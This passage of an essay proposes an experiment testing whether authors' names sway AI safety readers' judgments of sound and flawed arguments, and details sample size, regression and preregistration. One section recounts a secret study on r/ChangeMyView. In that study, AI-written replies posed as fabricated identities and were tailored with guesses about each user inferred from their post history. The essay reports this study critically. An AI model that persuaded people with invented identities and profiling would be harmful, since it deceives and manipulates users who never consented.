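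| Names hidden at random on a forum | Real posts with and without their authors' names | The effect of showing names in normal use, including on what people read |

True endorsements would be easier to collect. No careful person would knowingly endorse a flawed argument, but she could honestly say that she agreed with its conclusion, and her statement would be equally true of the sound and flawed versions. This method can compare a prominent endorser with an unknown one, but it can't easily separate fame from allegiance, because few people who aren't alarmed about AI will endorse an alarming conclusion.

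Revealing the name after a first rating appeals to readers who want to form their own impression. *Modesty and diversity*, a LessWrong post, suggests hiding names and vote counts while reading a discussion, then revealing them to form an all-things-considered view. In an experiment, the change between the two ratings would show how much weight a reader consciously gives to the author. It would miss any effect of the name on how charitably she read the text, because she would have read it before seeing the name. People may also dislike changing an answer, which could be why reviewers at the ITCS conference so rarely did. Letting some readers revise their rating without learning a name would allow researchers to subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

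Hiding names on a forum is the most realistic method, since people would be reading posts they had chosen and casting votes that counted. Taylor and colleagues' experiment on a news site provides a model. MIT Sloan reports that showing names there also made people vote faster, an effect that a questionnaire probably wouldn't reproduce. But because the forum experiment would only hide true names, it couldn't measure the full source effect for a given text. A high karma score might also make up for a missing name. The forum could estimate both effects by hiding names and scores independently, which would create four conditions.

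The joint texts suit the main experiment best because only they let researchers vary fame, allegiance and argument strength together. One-fifth of participants would read four unsigned texts. The others would read one text by each kind of author, in random order, so each of the five conditions would supply a fifth of the ratings. Everybody would read one text from each dispute, two of them sound and two flawed. Some people would read only unsigned texts because one unsigned text among three signed ones would look suspicious. After their last rating, these participants could also see one of the true names and revise their answer, which would add the reveal method with little extra work.

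### Style, suspicion and gossip

Regular readers may recognize a prominent writer's style. If they recognize it in an unsigned text, the unsigned condition becomes more like the signed one, as happens when peer reviewers unmask an author. If they recognize it in a text credited to the unknown co-author, they may guess that somebody else was involved. A single editor should therefore rewrite all 16 texts in the same plain style and remove the writers' favorite examples and phrases. At the end, participants who read the unsigned texts could try to guess the authors, as Scott Alexander's readers did.

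Many AI safety readers know about research on bias. Some will guess what the experiment is for, and they will know that ignoring the author's name looks best. In Javdani and Chang's experiment, 82 percent of the economists said that people should judge a statement by its content alone, yet the names affected their answers on average. A participant who suspects a test of deference may try harder than usual to judge the argument by its content.

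The researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was about, after the last rating and before any explanation. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would be a mistake, because those people may be more attentive or skeptical than the rest, and may be more common among AI safety readers than among machine learning researchers. A better check is to warn a small random subset at the start that the study is about authors' names. If the source effect is much smaller in that subset, suspicion reduces the effect, and a group with many suspicious readers could look less deferential than it is.

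Some participants won't notice the byline. Huber and colleagues asked reviewers afterwards whether they had noticed the author's name and whether it had changed their assessment. It would be useful to ask participants here the first question too, as long as it comes after all the ratings.

Participants may also tell each other what they read. AI safety readers share offices, group houses and online chats, and a single comment such as "mine was by somebody else" would reveal the design to thousands of people. The researchers could assign people who work for the same organization, or belong to the same local group, to the same set of bylines, as Huber and colleagues did with institutions. They could also send the invitations within a few days of each other and ask participants not to discuss the texts until a stated date. They should watch the forums too, so that if somebody reveals the design,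 they can compare answers from before and after.

### Consent and explanation

Participants can agree to take part without knowing every detail. The consent page would say that the study is about how people judge arguments about AI, that the researchers are withholding some information until the end, and that anyone can leave. Huber and colleagues' consent page also left out some details.

Huber and colleagues sent their explanation to all reviewers at the same time, so that nobody could reveal the design to people still taking part. The AI safety experiment should do the same. Its explanation would list all four co-authors of each text, mark the planted flaw and provide the sound version. Otherwise participants might go on believing a false claim about monitoring because a famous researcher appeared to have made it. After reading the explanation, participants should have another chance to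 withdraw their answers.

The named authors also face a risk, because a participant could post a screenshot of a flawed argument under a prominent name, and the screenshot might spread further than any correction. Every page should have a label identifying the text as research material, and each author should approve both versions before agreeing to take part.

Privacy needs more care than in the peer-review experiment. Huber and colleagues note that each of their reviewers saw only one version, so nobody could measure an individual's bias. Most participants in the AI safety experiment would see four kinds of author, so someone could calculate a deference score for each of them. A score based on four ratings would be almost worthless, but it could still embarrass a participant in a field where people know each other. The researchers should store names separately from ratings and publish only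 group results.

Gwern's 2012 experiment on LessWrong had looser standards. The people who wrote the posts had volunteered, but readers did not know that a coin flip had determined some of the praise and criticism in the comments. Gwern also posted genuine comments and cast votes from the second account to make it look like an ordinary user's. He argued that the expected effect on karma was zero, so no one was harmed, and that one more small influence hardly mattered when people are subject to so many. The first argument applies to the volunteers' scores, but not to a reader's objection to being deceived on a site she uses for honest discussion.

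### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

A much larger deception became public in April 2025, when the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly posting replies written by AI. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers' accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

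The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, says that they commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics that a model had made from the user's earlier posts and comments. In the third, a model imitated comments that had previously won deltas. The replies earned deltas 17, 18 and 9 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 3 percent for human comments.

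The researchers argued that persuasion needed testing in a real setting, because people in paid online experiments know they are being observed. They said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum once it was over. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

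The moderators replied, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that researchers had already studied AI manipulation extensively without experimenting on people who had not consented. They did not accept the study's novelty as an excuse. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the risk was low and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought it had damaged the forum because users might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

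The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch. Soon afterwards it said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

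The researchers' strongest point is that a visible AI label would have changed what they were trying to measure. That justifies leaving individual comments unlabeled, but they should still have told the moderators about the study. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. If they had refused, the researchers would have had reason to find another forum or a different method.

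The evidence from the secret experiment was also flawed. The researchers discarded posts that users had deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If a persuasive or irritating reply made users more likely to delete their posts, the percentages are biased. The human comments were not part of the random assignment. The three conditions also did not vary the invented identities, so the study can't show how much a claim such as "I am a Black man" added to the argument's persuasiveness. Those claims also gave readers false evidence, since a person's experience can be a good reason to believe what they say about it.

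LessWrong or the EA Forum could test the effect of names without any of this. The operators could announce that the site would hide some names and scores at random for three months, and let users opt out. Nobody would post under an invented identity, and readers could still click to reveal a name. The forum would have to record those clicks and still count the readers who clicked as part of the hidden-name group, because removing them would leave the readers who cared least about who wrote a post.

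## An experiment on AI safety readers: outcomes, sample size and interpretation

A prominent name could make someone more willing to open an essay, less likely to notice a mistake in it, or more confident in its conclusion. A single rating would mix these effects, so the researchers should measure six outcomes. The main one would be each reader's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the reasons support the conclusion.

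| Outcome | What the reader does | When a source effect is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to read | Picks one of four new texts after seeing only titles and bylines | Usually, since nobody can read everything |
| Support for each step | Rates every step of the argument from 0 to 10 | For facts she can't check, but not for arithmetic or logic |
| Flaw detection | Names the weakest step and says what, if anything, is wrong with it | Rarely |
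| Own impression | Gives the probability that the conclusion is true, going only by the reasons she knows | Only for facts she had to take on trust |
| All-things-considered view | Gives the probability again, counting what other people believe | Often |

The step ratings would show at which steps the author's name affects readers' confidence. A prominent author may well know how much research time is spent on coding, so her name can reasonably make a reader more confident in that figure, but it shouldn't make the reader more confident that speeding up half the work fivefold speeds up all of it fivefold.

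Asking "is there a mistake?" would put readers on guard, so the researchers should instead ask for the weakest step in every text, sound or flawed. Graders who can't see the bylines would then judge whether each answer identifies the planted flaw. The researchers should also count false alarms in the sound texts, because a reader could catch every flaw simply by objecting to everything. Even the weakest-step question may make readers more critical with each text, so readers should give their overall rating first, and the researchers should check whether the source effect shrinks between the first text and the fourth.

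The format of the probability questions can affect the answers. In AI Impacts' polls about AI risk, people changed their answers more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons marked with ranges also gave lower initial probabilities. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. The experiment should use typed numbers throughout. To make the estimates more precise, the researchers could ask for each reader's starting probabilities in the recruitment survey, well before the reader sees any text.

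A follow-up survey could test whether the effect of an author's name lasts. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, found that party cues still had about half their original effect three days later. The follow-up would have to come before readers are told about the study, since that explanation identifies the flaws, so some readers would believe a false claim for a few extra days.

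### Missing a flaw and changing a probability

Suppose a reader thinks an argument makes its conclusion 60 percent likely, then raises her estimate to 65 percent because the author is usually right. She knows how much weight she gave the name, so if she later learns that the author is less reliable than she thought, she can go back to 60.

Now suppose the name makes her read more charitably, and she misses the mistake about coding. She will sincerely report that the argument convinced her, and may then count the name a second time in her final probability. Anyone who asks for her own impression to get an independent opinion will get one that the author's reputation has already influenced. A source effect on flaw detection is therefore more troubling than one on the final probability.

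It may make sense for a busy reader to check reliable authors less carefully, but then finding no flaw should reassure her less. In this experiment, half the texts are flawed. If a reader catches half of the flaws and never raises a false alarm, a text in which she finds nothing has a 33 percent chance of being flawed. If she catches only 30 percent of the flaws under prominent names, the chance for those texts is 41 percent. A reader who skims a text makes a mistake if she trusts the result as if she had checked it thoroughly, though some extra trust in a prominent author would be understandable, because readers wouldn't know that flaws are equally common under every name.

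In the earlier experiment on positive and negative trial results, reviewers scrutinized the two versions very differently. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, they found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the negative one, and scored the identical methods sections 8.24 and 7.53, respectively. Seth Leopold, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Journal bias* that even reviewers who found the negative result uninteresting had no reason to grade its methods differently.

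Reviewers in that experiment found few errors, but it still detected a difference because the number they found roughly halved. A smaller change would be much harder to detect. If a prominent name makes readers miss a fifth of the flaws they would otherwise catch, the AI safety experiment needs about 385 readings of flawed texts under each kind of name when the detection rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, and about 3,200 when it falls from 10 to 8 percent. Reviewers often miss even serious errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which *BMJ* reviewers found, on average, only about three of nine major errors planted in each paper. The pretest of the flaws is therefore important for setting the sample size.

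### The regression

For the signed texts, the main analysis would be

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂S + β₃(P × S) + reader + argument + (argument × P) + error

P is +½ for a prominent author and −½ for an unknown one. S is +½ for the sound version of an argument and −½ for the flawed one. With this coding, β₁ is the average source effect, β₂ is the average content effect and β₃ is the interaction. In the invented example from the beginning, where the four groups' average ratings were 4.0, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.0, the regression would give β₁ = 1.0, β₂ = 2.0 and β₃ = −1.0. If the researchers coded P and S as 0 and 1 instead, β₁ would be 1.5, which is the source effect for flawed texts only and can easily be mistaken for the average.

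The "reader" term accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others, and the "argument" term for some arguments being more convincing. The "argument × P" term allows a prominent name to matter more for some arguments than others. The full analysis would add the author's view of AI, its interaction with prominence, and the reader's group. It would compare signed with unsigned texts separately, because an unsigned text has no value of P.

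### How many readers

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, each reader giving one rating, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 readers in each group, or 784 in total. Detecting an interaction of the same size would require four times as many, about 3,100, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

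Repeated ratings reduce these numbers because each reader serves as her own comparison. Suppose two ratings by the same reader have a correlation of 0.3 because some readers are more generous than others. In this experiment, each reader of signed texts rates two by prominent authors and two by unknown ones, so her generosity cancels out when the researchers subtract one pair of ratings from the other. Each pair should contain one sound and one flawed text, so that her generosity cancels out of the interaction too.

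| Effect of 0.2 standard deviations | Readers needed, one rating each | Readers needed, four ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent versus unknown author | 784 | 137 |
| Interaction with argument strength | 3,136 | 549 |
| Prominent author versus no name | 784 | 625 |

The saving is small in the last row because different people read the signed and unsigned texts. Of the 625 readers, 500 would see names and 125 would not. If readers differ in how strongly they respond to names, the numbers in the last column rise slightly. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in individual source effects, 137 would become 155.

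About 700 people in each group of readers, 560 of them reading signed texts, would therefore be enough for all three comparisons. With that many, the researchers could also detect a difference of 0.14 between the source effects in two groups. But there may not be 700 public critics of AI risk arguments to recruit. With 100 critics, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between their source effect and that of AI safety readers only if it were at least 0.28.

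Measuring flaw detection directly takes fewer readers than looking for its effect on ratings. Suppose readers give a text an average of 4 if they notice its flaw and 7 if they don't, and a prominent name lowers the share who notice from 50 to 35 percent. The average rating of flawed texts rises from 5.5 to 5.95, while the rating of sound texts stays at 7. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the interaction between the author's prominence and the text's soundness is about −0.23 standard deviations. With one rating per reader, the experiment would need about 2,500 people to detect that interaction, but only about 330 to detect the drop in the share who notice the flaw.

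### How many arguments

These calculations leave out differences between arguments. An author's name may matter a lot for an argument about monitoring and hardly at all for one about publishing model weights. In politics, the effect of party cues varies widely between issues. *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin, 2023) studied 34 policy issues and found that the choice of issue alone could plausibly account for one-third to two-thirds of the variation in party cue effects between published studies.

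Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, argue that researchers should treat the things participants respond to, such as faces or words, as a sample, just as they treat the participants. For this experiment, leaving out differences between individual readers' responses to names, their approach gives roughly

(standard error)² = 0.7 / readers + (standard deviation across arguments)² / arguments

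The 0.7 is the variance left after removing differences in how generous readers are in general. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first part. If the source effect varies across arguments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error can't fall below 0.2/√4 = 0.10 with four arguments or 0.2/√16 = 0.05 with sixteen. The table shows the best possible chance of detecting an average source effect of 0.2, even with unlimited readers.

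| Arguments | Smallest possible standard error | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 68% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 96% |

Judd and colleagues find that this ceiling surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always make a study powerful. They mention research on judging whether people are lying, in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

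An analysis that leaves out the "argument × P" term will look more precise than it is. Suppose names help some arguments and hurt others, so that the true average effect is zero. With eight arguments and 560 readers, the incomplete analysis would find a significant average effect about 38 percent of the time. With 5,600 readers, that would rise to about 76 percent, because the analysis would measure more exactly the average for those eight arguments, which differs from zero by chance. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), reanalyzes well-known data sets to show how much the omission can matter.

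The proposed experiment has 16 texts but only eight arguments, each in a sound and a flawed version. The two versions share a topic and most of their wording, so names will probably have similar effects on both. Eight arguments are too few. Doubling the number to 16, or 32 texts, would mean more work for the authors and judges but not for participants, who would each still read four texts. The new arguments should come from new disputes with new authors if possible. If the source effect varies mainly from one prominent author to another, more texts by the same people won't reduce the uncertainty. Clifford and Rainey's *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* describes how to combine results from the same experiment run on many topics at once.

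Researchers can also reduce variation by making the texts more alike, but Judd and colleagues warn that the results then apply only to similarly uniform material. If one editor rewrites all the texts in the same plain style, researchers will learn less about essays whose style is part of their appeal.

If the researchers can't write more arguments, they could limit their conclusion to the eight they tested. Having few arguments would be less of a problem for the comparison between groups of readers. For example, if authors' names matter more for the monitoring argument among both AI safety readers and machine learning researchers, that difference largely cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's source effect from the other's.

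### Five possible results

A source effect is too large if it exceeds the benchmark from the earlier algebra, which is the weight on the prior multiplied by the real difference in quality between prominent and unknown authors' essays. The researchers could estimate that difference by asking specialists to rate a random sample of ordinary essays on AI risk with the names removed. Readers' ratings of the same unsigned essays would show roughly how much error there is in a single reading. If prominent authors' essays are 0.4 standard deviations better and the right weight is about a half, the justified source effect is about 0.2, or perhaps anything from 0.1 to 0.3 given the uncertainty in both numbers. The warning in the instructions should push it towards the lower end.

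The table shows invented values for the source effect of prominence, in standard deviations of the overall rating. The 95 percent confidence intervals and the "flaws found" column are for AI safety readers.

| Result | AI safety readers | Each comparison group | Flaws found: unknown, prominent | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the benchmark | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 0.20 | 50%, 50% | Readers give names roughly the weight they deserve |
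| High in one group | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.72) | 0.20 | 50%, 35% | AI safety readers are too deferential, and names affect how they read |
| Equally high in all groups | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.62) | 0.50 | 50%, 50% | Everyone probably gives names too much weight, and AI safety readers are not unusual |
| No clear effect | 0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) | 0.05 | 50%, 45% | The experiment can't tell |
| Allegiance without prestige | 0.00 (−0.12 to 0.12) | 0.00 | 50%, 50% | Fame makes little difference, but the author's side may |

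The interval in the first row is still consistent with readers giving authors' names slightly too much or too little weight. An average near the benchmark could also result from half the readers ignoring names and the other half deferring to them heavily.

In the second row, a difference in how well the groups judge arguments can't explain the source effect of 0.60. Even a reader who learned nothing from the text should give the prior a weight of at most 1, so the justified effect can't be larger than the real difference of 0.4. AI safety readers might, however, sincerely believe that prominent authors' essays are 1.2 standard deviations better. With a weight of a half, that belief would produce an effect of 0.60, though it would not explain the missed flaws. The researchers should therefore ask participants, after all the ratings, how good they expect each kind of author's arguments to be.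 If readers do hold this belief, showing them the specialists' ratings might correct it.

An effect of 0.50 in all three groups would support Garfinkel's worry that readers defer too much. Because the benchmark is uncertain, the researchers would be more confident in the comparison between groups than in the claim that every group defers too much. If all three effects were 0.20, there would be no reason to criticize any group.

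The fourth row is the easiest to misreport. The estimate of 0.05 isn't significantly different from zero, but that doesn't show that AI safety readers ignore famous names, because the interval also includes the benchmark of 0.2 and an excessive 0.35. To claim that prominence has no important effect, the researchers should show that the whole 90 percent interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For an 80 percent chance of showing this when the true effect is zero, they need a standard error of about 0.068 or less. Sixteen arguments and 560 readers would give 0.061, but eight arguments would never be enough, however many people took part. Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't necessarily be good news, because readers may be ignoring useful evidence or may have guessed the purpose of the study.

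In the last row, suppose AI safety readers rate a text 0.5 standard deviations higher when its author is alarmed about AI, while critics rate it 0.5 lower. Each group may believe that its own side usually argues better, but they can't both be right. A benchmark for each side's authors would show which group's belief was more accurate.

The interaction between author prestige and argument strength helps explain a source effect, but there is no single value that rational readers should show. If prominent names add 0.4 to the ratings of flawed texts and nothing to those of sound ones, and readers also miss more flaws under those names, the natural explanation is that they read less critically. If they find just as many flaws, they may have noticed the mistake and assumed that a prominent author had a better version of the argument in mind.

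### What to preregister

Six outcomes and three groups of readers allow at least 18 tests of the source effect. If names had no effect at all and the tests were independent, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers should therefore name one main test in advance, the effect of prominence on AI safety readers' overall ratings, and correct the others for their number. They should also register:

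- the regression, including the "argument × P" term, and the values they will use for P and S
- the number of readers, the closing date, and what they will do if somebody reveals the design early
- the rules for classifying readers and for deciding whether an answer identifies the flaw
- how they will treat people who drop out, guess the purpose or don't notice the byline
- the smallest source effect they consider important
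- the benchmark, with its range of uncertainty

Researchers register the benchmark less often than the rest, but it matters as much here. Someone who has already seen a source effect of 0.35 can find reasons to think that prominent authors are very good, or only slightly better than everyone else. So the researchers should complete the ratings of ordinary essays before they look at any of the experiment's results.

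The experimenters could also ask someone who thinks AI safety readers defer too much, and someone who doubts it, to write down what result they each expect and what would change their minds. If both accept the design before the experiment, neither can easily dismiss the result.

The researchers can keep participants from finding the plan, which Okike and colleagues feared, by using a registry that records the plan's date but keeps its contents private until the study ends. They should publish the texts at the end, but a team repeating the experiment shouldn't simply reuse them. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends collecting a new and often larger set of materials, to check that the result didn't depend on peculiarities of the first set.

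### How the consensus formed

The experiment measures how AI safety readers respond to new texts now, but many of them made up their minds about advanced AI years ago. Even if the experiment is large, the results are precise, and prominent names have almost no effect, we couldn't conclude that these readers came to fear advanced AI because of the arguments.

Suppose 1,000 people adopted a view because a writer they admired held it. Over the next decade, they all examined the arguments. The 700 who found them weak stopped reading the forums, and the 300 who were convinced stayed. Those 300 may now judge new texts carefully and show no source effect, even though they all originally deferred to the writer.

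The opposite history is also possible. Three hundred people might have worked through the arguments when the authors were unknown, found them convincing, and come to trust the authors, who then became prominent as a result. These readers might now show a large source effect, even though their consensus began with the arguments.

The experiment also gives everyone both sides of disputes the researchers chose. On a forum, a prominent writer can influence beliefs by choosing which questions to raise and by drawing readers to some arguments while others go unread. A reader who has seen mostly arguments for one side can judge each one without regard to its author and still end up with a view that depends on who was famous.

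Old posts and comments could provide some evidence about what happened, because they record when people changed their minds and what reasons they gave. But people may not know that a name influenced them. The forums could also randomly hide authors' names from some new members for their first year, then compare what the two groups believe. This would show how names affect people joining now, who arrive after the consensus has formed and already know what most members think.
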